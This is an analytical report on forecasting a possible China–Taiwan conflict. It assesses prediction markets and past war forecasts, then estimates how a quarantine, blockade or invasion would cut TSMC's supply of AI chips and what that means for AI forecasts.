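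Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50%: favorites won more often than their prices implied, and long shots less often. The distortion was generally worse when the outcome was far off. Le measures it with a slope, *b*, that converts a price *p* into a better probability *q*:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

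If the slope, *b*, is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. The other term, *a*, corrects for a general tilt toward "yes" or "no". The average slope for political contracts on Polymarket was 1.45. Applying that slope to the 13% price for a Chinese offensive by the end of 2027, with *a* set to zero, gives log-odds of 1.45 × ln(0.13/0.87) = −2.76, or a probability of about 6%.

That correction supports the earlier argument that the price is probably too high, but the 6% figure is less reliable because Le's political category covers elections and government policy as well as anything about war, and wars may follow a different pattern. Kalshi's data can't show whether they do, because US law prohibits US-licensed exchanges from offering contracts on war.

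*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 208 unscheduled events in geopolitical conflicts covered on Polymarket, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks, and dated each by the first report on the web. Among events that already had a contract trading, the main contract stood at 50% or more for only 56% one day before that report and 43% a week before. For 51 scheduled central bank decisions, the share was 100% a day before and 98% a week before. The median price the day before was 97% for talks, meetings and calls, but 32% for military strikes.

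Polymarket has advertised that its prices are 90.4% accurate one month before a market closes, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50%. But 74% of the platform's yes-or-no markets end in "no", so a trader who always bet on "no" would be right about three-quarters of the time. Fan and colleagues argue that platforms should also report how many of the events that happened had a high price beforehand.

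That measure can mislead too. Suppose a market prices ten possible strikes at 30% each and three happen. The prices were perfectly calibrated, even though every strike that happened was priced below 50%. The 32% median therefore shows that an attack can follow a low price the next day, but it doesn't prove that the prices were wrong. It is also consistent with Le's finding that long shots are overpriced. Even if very few contracts at 5% pay out, there are so many of them that they can account for a good share of the surprises.

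Fan and colleagues also compared contracts on the same question with different deadlines, to separate the information in prices about whether an event will happen from the information about when. If a contract for March costs 20 cents and one for December costs 80, traders see an 80% chance of the event by December and, if it happens by then, a one-in-four chance that it happens by March. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing, and most of that appeared once the event already looked likely. When the chance of an event was below 20%, as it is for Taiwan, prices predicted its timing less accurately than an assumption of equal risk every day did. Small differences between the 2026 and 2027 contracts on Taiwan are therefore poor evidence about which year is more dangerous.

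### Ukraine before February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the closest recent parallel, because a large power attacked a neighbor it claimed as historically its own. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists five of the platform's forecasts from the ten weeks before the February 24 invasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) adds one from Metaculus and one from Manifold.

| Date | Platform | Chance of an invasion | Brier score |
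|---|---|---|---|
| December 12 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| January 18 | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| January 31 | Metaculus | 44% | 0.31 |
| February 12 | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| February 14 | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| February 19 | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |
| February 22 | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |

Metaculus describes its forecast as "steadily increasing", but the figure for January 31 shows that it fell for a while. The forecast was still well ahead of Manifold's, which barely reached 50% before the invasion. Astral Codex Ten thought that Metaculus also compared well with Good Judgment's superforecasters, though differences in wording made it hard to be sure.

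The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) shows a final forecast of 89% from 174 people. The question resolved on February 28, 2022, four days after the invasion began. The final figure does not show how much warning a reader would have had in January.

Even the early forecasts took account of an obvious danger. When RAND's question opened on December 10, US intelligence had already counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border and reported plans for an invasion with 175,000. Two days later, the Metaculus forecast was still 35%. Someone forecasting AI five years ahead has no such troop movements to go on, so the fair comparison is with forecasts made in 2017 for the five years to 2022. The rise from 35% to 89% shows that forecasters respond to a build-up, which helps with short-term warning but not with weighting long-term scenarios.

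International relations scholars predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than its 2014 intervention in Crimea. In *Snap Poll 16*, which opened on December 16, 2021, Peterson, Tierney and Powers (2022) asked scholars in the United States whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian forces or in additional parts of Ukraine within a year. According to Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know. In February 2014, on the eve of Russia's operation in Crimea, only 14% of 905 scholars expected Russian forces to intervene, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention?*

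The improvement is smaller than it looks because the later question covered a year rather than just the current crisis, and a limited advance in the Donbas region would have counted as a yes. Some experts were still skeptical in the final weeks before the invasion, as in Duke Today's *Neither War Nor Quick Solution Expected in Russia-Ukraine Standoff, Experts Say* (2022), which appeared that month.

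In 2022, the strategist Edward Luttwak correctly saw that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that Vladimir Putin would not try because he "is not a fool". An argument that China will not invade Taiwan in 2027 because its military reforms are unfinished could also be wrong if Xi Jinping believed his forces were better than they are.

Forecasters who expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine often misjudged what came next. On the first day of the war, Metaculus's estimate of the chance that Kyiv would fall by April 1 reached 90%. It was still 69% a few days later, but the city did not fall. Estimates of how long a Taiwan conflict would interrupt chip exports therefore deserve less confidence than estimates of the chance that a conflict begins.

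Metaculus earned its reputation on geopolitics partly from its Ukraine forecasts, but one success doesn't establish a track record. A reader commenting on *Predicting a global catastrophe*, an online essay about those forecasts, noted that the platform's results on geopolitics looked good but covered relatively few questions.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The markets' best-known success in forecasting a military attack came in June 2025, when President Trump was considering strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets* (2025) reports that markets put the chance of American strikes by the end of the week at 58%, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. But 58% is only slightly above even odds, and bombers were already on their way to Iran.

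The American attack of February 28, 2026, which began the war with Iran, is a better test because Polymarket had listed the same question with 63 different deadlines. Fan and colleagues give these prices:

| Date of price | Strike by | Price | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 | January 31 | 78% | No | 0.61 |
| January 30 | February 28 | about 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| February 21 | February 28 | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
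| February 21 | March 31 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |
| February 21 | December 31 | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| February 27 | February 28 | 7% | Yes | 0.86 |

In January, traders expected the attack sooner than it came, and by the day before it came, at the end of February, they had almost stopped expecting it. They correctly forecast the year of the attack but misjudged the week. The year matters far more for a scenario that runs to 2030, so the Iran case is moderately encouraging. It would be alarming for someone who planned to move equipment out of Taiwan as soon as the price rose.

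Some of the information reflected in market prices on military operations may come from insiders. Fan and colleagues cite a report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million in the hours before the February attack. Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on the timing of strikes against Iran, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions*. American prosecutors have accused a Special Forces sergeant of doing the same before the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Lazarus's *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets*.

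A Taiwan market would probably benefit less from such leaks, because the decision would be Beijing's and a Chinese officer who bet on it would risk far more than an American one. Even if an officer did bet, the information would probably affect the price only days or hours before the attack. Across all the conflicts Fan and colleagues studied, adding the recent trades of new, large or skilled accounts to current prices didn't improve predictions of whether an event was about to happen.

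### Scoring the Taiwan record

Several prominent people have given dates for a possible war over Taiwan, some of which have passed. Most of the warnings below come from von Sydow's list. Robert O'Brien was a US national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Gilday headed the US Navy.

| Who and when | Warning | Period ends | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, 2021 | Invasion within two years | 2023 | No invasion |
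| Gilday, October 2022 | Window for an invasion could come in 2022 or 2023 | End of 2023 | No invasion |
| O'Brien, 2023 | Invasion could come within two years | 2025 | No invasion |
| Minihan, early 2023 | "Gut" feeling of a US war with China in 2025 | End of 2025 | No war |
| Davidson, March 2021 | Threat "manifest" within six years | March 2027 | Three months left |
| Mastro, 2022 | 100% chance of some use of force within five years | 2027 | Open |
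| Moore | Invasion "more likely than not" before the party congress | October 2027 | Open |
| Pottinger, April 2023 | More than 50% chance of invasion within ten years | April 2033 | Open |

None of the four warnings that have expired came with a probability, and Gilday said only what could happen, so they can't be given Brier scores. Mastro's forecast can be scored because she gave a number. If 2027 ends without any use of force, she will score 1.0, the worst possible result. But she didn't define "some sort of use of force", so people could disagree about whether a violent clash between coast guards proved her right.

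The forecasting platforms have a longer list of resolved questions:

| Question | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: hostilities to annex Taiwan by May 31, 2021 | 5% | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: seizure of any Taiwan-held island before April 1, 2023 | 1% | No |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: invasion, blockade or attack on the main island, three six-month periods | 0.5%, 0.33% and 0% | No |
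| Good Judgment Open: confrontation that kills two or more before October 1, 2025 | 1% | No |
| Metaculus: full-scale blockade before 2025 | not shown | No |
| Polymarket, from the Council on Foreign Relations: invasion in 2025 | 6% | No |

All of these forecasts score well, and even the 6% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.0036, but someone who answered 0% every time would have scored perfectly and been useless as a source of warning. The RAND and Good Judgment Open figures are the last ones before each question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. The record would be more informative if it showed the forecasts from the first day of each period.

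RAND's forecasting initiative has ended and its website is now a read-only archive, so its forecasters will not add to their record or update their estimate of 2% a year.

Years without an invasion count more heavily against the confident warnings, because those warnings gave peace a low probability. Suppose O'Brien's statements meant a 70% chance of an invasion in each two-year period, while a rival forecaster gave 5%. O'Brien's forecast then gave the first period a 30% chance of passing without an invasion, and the rival's gave it 95%. Someone who began by trusting the two equally should now favor the rival by 95 to 30, or about three to one. After a second period without an invasion, the odds are ten to one. If O'Brien meant only a 15% chance, the odds after both periods are just five to four. Because he gave no number, we can't tell how much those years should count against him.

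### What five quiet years show

The same method shows that the absence of a war is weak evidence of how large a small risk is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of conflict is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, and five years then pass without a conflict.

- If the yearly risk is 2%, the chance of five quiet years is 0.98⁵, or 90%.
- If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance is 0.90⁵, or 59%.

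The forecaster should now give the 2% view a probability of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.59), or about 60%, and the 10% view about 40%. The average yearly risk falls only from 6% to 5.2%. The 2% view would reach a probability of 90% only after 26 quiet years.

Small disagreements between forecasts are practically impossible to settle by counting years without a conflict. If yearly risks of 2% and 3% seemed equally likely at first, five quiet years would raise the probability that 2% is correct from 50% to only 51%, and reaching 90% would take more than two centuries. A yearly risk of 15%, within the range that scholars gave for a use of force in 2023, still leaves a 52% chance of four years without one.

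The example also assumes that the risk is constant. The alternative to a steady 2% might be a risk of 1% a year until now and 6% from now on, because China's military will soon be ready. Five years without a conflict would then have a 95% chance under the rising risk and a 90% chance under the steady one, so the past five years of peace would be slight evidence for the rising risk. People who argue that Taiwan is safe because past warnings were wrong are assuming that nothing important has changed.

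Evidence of preparation can change a forecast much more than a quiet year does. Suppose a visible build-up on the scale needed for a landing would occur in 80% of the years in which China invaded, and in 2% of the years in which it didn't. Seeing one would multiply the odds of an invasion by 40. A forecaster who had put the risk for the year at 3% would have to raise it to about 55%.

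## Which forms of conflict would matter most for AI

The forms of conflict differ more in their effect on AI than in their probability. A quarantine might delay some chips by a few weeks, while an invasion could remove most of the world's chip supply for years. The size of the loss depends on which production steps happen in Taiwan and how soon plants elsewhere could take them over.

### What Taiwan contributes to an AI chip

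Several companies help make an AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs large models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces the steps for a typical one. Nvidia designs it, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Advanced packaging, usually TSMC's CoWoS technology, joins the two. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the servers.

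AI depends on Taiwan most for processors and packaging. Server assembly is the easiest step to move, because the Taiwanese companies Hon Hai and Wistron already have plants abroad. The memory comes from South Korean and American companies.

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chip production vary because they measure different things. Bloomberg Economics, which published five scenarios for the Taiwan Strait in February 2026, puts Taiwan at 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. That total includes processors for phones and PCs, some of which Samsung and Intel make for themselves. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives Taiwan over 78% of the foundry market, the business of making chips that other companies design. AI forecasters need the share for AI chips alone, which CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts above 90%.

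Production is also concentrated within TSMC. Most AI chips use versions of its five-nanometer process, and probably only two or three plants support that process, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Damage to a few plants could therefore matter more than one would expect from the size of Taiwan's chip industry.

### What plants elsewhere can replace

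TSMC's main alternative site is near Phoenix, Arizona. On December 4, 2026, the company broke ground on its fifth chip factory (or "fab") there and added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already promised to invest in the United States (Deutscher 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The site should eventually have 12 fabs, at least two of them for packaging. It already produces chips in volume, and Apple expects the number of its chips made there to pass 100 million by the end of the year.

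Most of TSMC's Arizona site will take years to add to chip supply. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first fab was increasing its output of four-nanometer chips, the second would start receiving equipment in late 2026, and the third would do so in September 2027. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC aims to produce three-nanometer chips in volume at the second fab in the second half of 2027, but has announced no production date for the fifth.

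US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production to move to the United States. Taiwan's government calls that impossible (The Star, *Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'*, 2026). Economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced manufacturing to be in the United States by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029 (Focus Taiwan, *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029*, 2026). Taiwan has an interest in remaining indispensable, so its officials may understate how much can move. But a fab that TSMC only began building in December 2026 is unlikely to change the US share much by 2029.

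Losing Taiwan in 2029 would leave the world with roughly 23.5% of its normal supply of AI processors. This assumes that TSMC makes 90% of them and has 15% of its capacity in Arizona, so that Arizona would provide 13.5% of the normal supply (0.15 × 90%) and other companies 10%.

The United States could raise that share by making fewer phone chips. Suppose that AI chips take up 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity worldwide. If the Arizona plants made only AI chips, they could supply 15/40 of TSMC's usual AI output, and the world would keep about 44% of its normal supply instead of 24%. Companies would have to adapt their designs to the processes available in Arizona, and the chips would still need to be packaged.

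Packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, could be the tighter limit. In a blockade, a processor made in Arizona would be useless if only a plant in Taiwan could package it. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor in June to expand packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). But TSMC also plans 16 fabs and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, and Taiwan's economy minister doubts that the United States will ever match them, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

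### The chips already installed

A conflict would interrupt the supply of new chips, but chips already installed would keep running. AI companies could continue to train and serve models in data centers in Texas or Ireland the day after an invasion. AI chips typically have a life of only a few years, but owners would probably keep them longer in a shortage.

A conflict would first slow the growth of AI. Suppose the world's installed compute doubles every year. If all deliveries stop for three months and growth then resumes at its old pace, the stock will be about 16% smaller than it would have been. After a one-year stop it will be half as large, and after two years a quarter as large. If a quarter of the supply continues during a one-year interruption, the stock will grow from 100 to 125 instead of 200, leaving it 37.5% smaller than it would have been without the conflict.

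TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that chips, not electricity, limit the building of AI data centers, according to the technology newsletter Stratechery. If he is right, customers would have installed almost every accelerator that TSMC failed to deliver because of a conflict.

### Quarantine: what the coast guard did in 2026

In June 2026, China practiced some steps of a quarantine. On June 6, state media announced a "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation" east of Taiwan, in response to plans by Japan and the Philippines to discuss a maritime boundary. The next day, four Chinese government ships entered restricted waters off southern Taiwan, and Taiwan sent seven coast guard vessels to drive them out, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan “Expels” Chinese Ships from Restricted Waters* (2026).

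Chinese crews also began to radio merchant ships. Taiwan's coast guard said on June 9 that the crews were asking ships for their origin and destination and claiming jurisdiction (Blanchard, 2026, *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships*). On July 1, Taiwan told its ships off the east coast to ignore any demand to board or inspect them and said its coast guard would intervene if necessary. Three days later, China sent a second patrol to replace the first (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026, *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback*).

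By the end of November, China had publicized at least seven patrols, or a little more than one a month. gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026) reports that officials in Taiwan believe China is practicing for a blockade. None of these reports describes Chinese crews boarding a merchant ship or turning one back, so the patrols are not yet a quarantine.

China's patrols were also too small and too far away to control Taiwan's trade. In the November patrol, Taiwan detected two ships, one of them 186 nautical miles east of an island off the southeast coast. Taiwan's three terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG) are all on the west coast. The patrols are better evidence that China wants to establish a legal claim to police these waters than that it's about to close them.

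The research firm Continuum Economics expects China to proceed in small steps, from radio calls to inspections, boardings, searches and seizures. It would consider all of these together a full quarantine. After the first patrols, it raised its estimate of the chance of a full quarantine in 2027 or 2028 from 10–15% to 20%, and put the chance of some measure beyond radio calls above 50%. The first boarding would be the clearest sign of escalation, and it would be dangerous because Taiwan has promised to intervene.

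### What a quarantine would do to the plants

Finished AI chips are small and valuable enough to leave by air, so a quarantine limited to ships would barely affect exports at first. The plants would be more exposed through their imports of fuel, chemicals and spare parts. Taiwan's stocks of fuel determine how long they could keep running:

| Fuel | Share of Taiwan's electricity | How long the stock lasts without imports |
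|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 43–48% | 10–12 days |
| Coal | 35% | 40 days to seven weeks |
| Crude oil | small | 140–150 days |

The ranges combine figures from CSIS and the Taipei Times. Taiwan plans to raise its minimum gas stock to 14 days in 2027, which would make very little difference.

A one-week quarantine, as in the milder CSIS scenario, would end before Taiwan ran out of natural gas. After two weeks without gas tankers, Taiwan would lose nearly half its electricity. TSMC uses about 9% of the island's supply, so the government could keep TSMC's plants running if it was willing to cut off homes and other factories. But chip plants need steady power, and a short outage can ruin the wafers being processed.

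The outcome would depend heavily on shipping companies and insurers. China would not have to stop every tanker if a few seizures persuaded other owners to stay away. It might not even have to announce a quarantine. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies ran an exercise called "Energy Siege" in which cyberattacks and administrative obstacles quietly turned into a "shadow" quarantine of Taiwan's energy imports (FDD, 2025).

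China could lift a quarantine in a day, and chip supply would recover almost at once if the plants had kept running. A reasonable guess is that a full quarantine would cut the supply of new AI chips by 20% for three months, though the range is wide. The loss would be close to zero if gas tankers kept arriving, and could approach that of a blockade if they didn't.

### Blockade: the CSIS wargames

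The most detailed study of a blockade is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), for which CSIS ran 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21 of them, the organizers fixed how far each side could escalate. China's options ranged from coast guard boardings through submarines and mines to a wider war. Taiwan could fight with or without American help. In the other five games, the players decided how far to escalate. CSIS used computer models to calculate how many ships arrived each week and how much electricity Taiwan could generate.

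Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20 weeks if no new supplies arrived. In a baseline case in which nothing got through, Taiwan's electricity fell to 20% of normal in week nine, enough only for emergency services, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Defense News (2025) reported from the study that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level. TSMC's normal consumption would take almost half of the remaining electricity.

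The results varied widely with the level of force. Taiwan could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and maritime militia without American help. (CSIS calls this a blockade, but it is a quarantine by the definition used here.) But once China used submarines and mines, Taiwan fighting alone lost 40% of the ships bound for the island.

American convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with enormous losses. In one game, electricity fell to 35% of normal and recovered fully within 20 weeks. The United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. A forecaster who expects the United States to break a blockade should still allow for several months of lost chip production.

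Two of the five games without fixed limits ended in general war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. In other games, the players found a way to stop. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a blockade would stay limited, but they also shouldn't conclude that a real one has a 40% chance of becoming a general war, because five games are too few and players risk nothing by escalating. Cancian and colleagues also found that a blockade was a poor first step toward an invasion, because it put other countries on alert and China lost forces that it would need for a landing.

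If China closed Taiwan's airspace as well as the sea, chip exports would stop on the first day, long before the power ran out. The energy results are therefore little help in estimating how quickly a blockade would affect AI companies. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks. Taiwan's power supply would matter more for the recovery, because plants that had kept running could ship their accumulated chips when the blockade ended, while idle plants might need months to resume exports.

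Some blockades are also harder to end than others. China could recall its ships and aircraft, but Lin and colleagues point out that mines are difficult to remove or deactivate, so commercial ships might stay away even after Beijing agreed to end the blockade. Missile damage to ports or power stations would delay recovery further.

### Seizure of an offshore island

China's seizure of an offshore island would probably have almost no direct effect on chip supply. The most exposed target may be the Pratas Islands, which have no permanent civilian population and lie more than 400 kilometers from Taiwan. By the end of October 2026, Taiwan had driven Chinese coast guard vessels out of the surrounding waters 13 times that year, according to gCaptain's *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026).

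If China took Pratas, airlines might avoid the area for a few days, and new sanctions could slow trade in components. An attack on Penghu would be more serious because the islands lie in the strait between China and Taiwan's west-coast ports, and fighting there could disrupt shipping to the main island.

China would be unlikely to give a captured outlying island back, so the political effects would last longer than the disruption. Cancian and colleagues think a seizure might push Taiwan further from China and closer to the United States. It would also give chip companies another reason to build outside Taiwan, which could reduce the damage from a later war.

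### Invasion

An invasion could stop chip production in several ways at once. In the Bloomberg Economics war scenario, China opens with missile strikes, and because many military targets are close to industrial areas, even accurate strikes might damage the fabs. Cyberattacks and severed cables could cut off their power and water. China would probably also impose a blockade, and engineers might refuse to work or be unable to reach the fabs.

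Chip production would therefore stop within hours or days, even if no missile hit a fab. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible because the island is small and weapons stocks are limited. The loss of chips could last much longer than the fighting, because intact plants would need power, staff and foreign suppliers to restart, and destroyed ones would need replacing.

A war could also reduce the supply of memory. Two of the three companies that supply high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would disrupt ports in South Korea and Japan. There might then be too little memory to finish accelerators even if the fabs in Arizona were working. A memory shortage is much less likely in a quarantine or an island seizure, and is another reason to expect an invasion to reduce the supply of compute by more than Taiwan's share alone implies.

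### Published estimates of cost and delay

Bloomberg Economics estimates the first-year change in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, for each scenario:

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | Lasts a year; US–China trade stops; China halts its own chip exports |
| Blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | Lasts a year; the world loses Taiwan's chips; 50% US–China tariffs |
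| Higher tension | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | Small disruption to Taiwan's trade; 25% US–China tariffs |

The other two scenarios are a continuation of the status quo and a reconciliation. Bloomberg Economics considers higher tension the most likely of the five and gives a full blockade a low probability.

Bloomberg Economics' figures imply that the war would cost about $10.6 trillion, close to the $10 trillion that the Institute for Economics and Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity. Their estimates for a blockade differ much more. Bloomberg's estimated loss of 5.3% of the world economy is about $5.9 trillion if the economy is the same size as in the war estimate, more than twice the institute's $2.7 trillion. The assumed length of the blockade could explain the gap. Bloomberg assumes a full year to make its scenarios comparable, although it expects a real blockade to end much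 sooner.

These figures are a poor guide to the loss of compute. They include losses in cars, shipping and financial markets, and they assume the world loses 62% of its most advanced logic chips, whereas the loss of AI chips would be closer to 90%. But a market crash could also reduce investment in data centers, so AI companies might not be able to pay for all the chips they had planned to buy.

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's output rest on less analysis. IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* estimates that one advanced fab would take three to five years and more than $20 billion to build. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) asserts that no country could replace Taiwan's supply in less than five years. The two estimates don't conflict, because the first covers only a single plant.

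TSMC's experience in Arizona is better evidence. The company announced the project in 2020, and its first fab was still increasing production in mid-2026, after five years of construction. At the second fab, TSMC is allowing about a year from when the equipment arrives to volume production. The delay after an invasion would therefore depend on how many fab buildings were already standing. A fab waiting for its equipment might add to chip supply within a year or two, while a new site would take about five years.

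War would probably lengthen both periods. TSMC built in Arizona with help from its engineers in Taiwan, many of whom would be unavailable during a war. Countries would also be competing for the same equipment. Emergency spending and faster permits would help, but training thousands of engineers would still be slow.

### Who would lose more compute

China loses more GDP than the United States in all three Bloomberg Economics scenarios in the table, but the United States would probably lose more compute. *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025) notes that US rules bar TSMC from supplying Chinese companies with chips of seven nanometers or below, so China has had to develop its own AI chips, which are fewer and less advanced but don't come from Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore argues that an invasion would hurt the West's AI much more than China's, and could give China a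 decisive advantage.

The first part of that argument is sound, but the second depends on what happens to the fabs. The table uses invented numbers for three outcomes. In peacetime, American companies receive 100 units of new compute a year and Chinese companies receive 15, including 10 from Chinese fabs.

| Outcome | New US compute per year | New Chinese compute per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
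| Peace | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| The plants are destroyed | 20 | 7 | 2.9 to 1 |
| China captures the plants and restarts some of them | 20 | 30 | 0.7 to 1 |
| A settlement eases the US chip controls | 90 | 25 | 3.6 to 1 |

If the plants are **destroyed**, both countries get fewer new chips. The Chinese figure falls to 7 because Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cause a 30% chip shortfall in China. The American lead in new chips shrinks, but the lead in installed chips lasts longer. If the United States began with 150 units and China with 25, the ratio would fall only from 6 to 1 to 5.3 to 1 after a year. China would need several such years, or much faster growth at home, to catch up.

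**Capture** of TSMC's plants is the worst outcome for the United States and the hardest for China to achieve. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises that included this outcome. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and China invaded to take the plants. The invasions severely set back American companies and sometimes benefited China if it could resume production.

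Captured plants would need cooperative engineers, along with equipment, parts and software from the United States, Europe and Japan. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the chip industry. The plants could therefore stand idle for years. The war games are useful for showing what players think of, but the players may have overestimated how easily an army can run a chip plant.

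A **settlement** could help China even if no chip plants were destroyed. Beijing might end a quarantine in return for looser controls on chip sales, and Washington might accept if it feared a war. When chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that an American company can't buy. In the table, the total supply stays at 115 units, but the American lead in new chips falls almost as far as it does when the plants are destroyed.

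China might also try to buy control of TSMC. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese pressure cuts the company's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Beijing then offers to buy 51% of it and guarantee safe passage to the island. The plants and staff would remain in place, so production could continue, whereas it probably couldn't after an invasion. But foreign suppliers could still withdraw, and Taiwan's government would have to agree to give up its most important company.

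### Can a milder conflict matter more?

A forecaster can compare the forms of conflict by multiplying each one's likelihood by the share of new AI chips it would remove and by the length of the disruption. The table gives the loss in months of the world's normal output and sets the likelihood of an invasion at 1.

| Form | Relative likelihood | Share of new AI chips lost | Duration, with restart | Loss if it happens | Loss × likelihood |
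|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore-island seizure | 2 | about 0% | days | about 0 | about 0 |
| Full quarantine | 2.7 | 20% | 3 months | 0.6 months | 1.6 |
| Blockade | 1.5 | 90% | 6 months | 5.4 months | 8.1 |
| Invasion | 1 | 70% on average | 4 years | 33.6 months | 33.6 |

The figure for a quarantine comes from Continuum Economics, which puts a full quarantine at 20% and both a blockade and an invasion at 5–10%. Most specialists think a blockade is more likely than an invasion, so the table uses 1.5 for a blockade. The likelihood of an island seizure and all the loss figures are rough judgments based on the evidence above. The loss from an invasion starts at 90% and shrinks as plants elsewhere expand. Each conflict counts once, under the most severe form it reaches.

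With these numbers, an invasion accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected loss, even though it is the least likely event in the table. A blockade would have to be 6.2 times as likely as an invasion to contribute as much expected loss, and a quarantine 56 times as likely. An invasion would still contribute the most if a blockade lasted a year and the plants needed three more months to restart. The loss from the blockade would then be 13.5 months and its weighted figure 20, well below the 33.6 for an invasion.

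The result is more sensitive to what happens to the plants in an invasion. If half of all invasions fail quickly and leave the plants able to restart after a year, the average loss from an invasion falls to about 22 months. A blockade would then need to be only four times as likely as an invasion for the expected losses to be equal. That ratio would be reasonable for someone who thinks China would attempt a blockade much more readily than a landing.

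A blockade can matter more than an invasion if an AI forecast ends soon after the conflict begins. If the forecast ends six months after the start, either one would eliminate 5.4 months of output in that period, and the blockade matters more because it is more likely. With these numbers, the invasion matters more once the forecast extends more than nine months past the start of the conflict. A blockade therefore deserves more attention in a forecast for 2028 than in one for 2035.

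The order can also change if the question is who leads in AI. Suppose a quarter of quarantines end in a settlement that eases the chip controls. Such a settlement would be about two-thirds as likely as an invasion (2.7 × 0.25). In the earlier example, such a settlement narrows the American lead in new chips almost as much as the destruction of the plants does. A forecaster who cares mainly about the balance between the United States and China should therefore give the quarantine far more attention than its 0.6 months of lost chips would justify.

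## How AI scenarios and forecasts have handled the risk

Some AI forecasters leave out a Taiwan conflict, some include it in a scenario without giving its probability, and a few multiply their forecast by the probability that no war interferes. Explicit probabilities are rare, and the most complete set dates from 2023.

### Forecasts that leave a conflict out

Forecasters of AI progress typically extend past trends in compute and algorithms to estimate when AI will reach some milestone. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. These forecasts account for a war only if the forecaster explicitly includes one.

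The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes some of the best-known AI forecasts and also published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. According to the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the group's "all-things-considered" forecasts don't mention a possible conflict over Taiwan. A reader could easily assume that they allow for a war, because the label suggests that they include whatever the forecaster thinks relevant.

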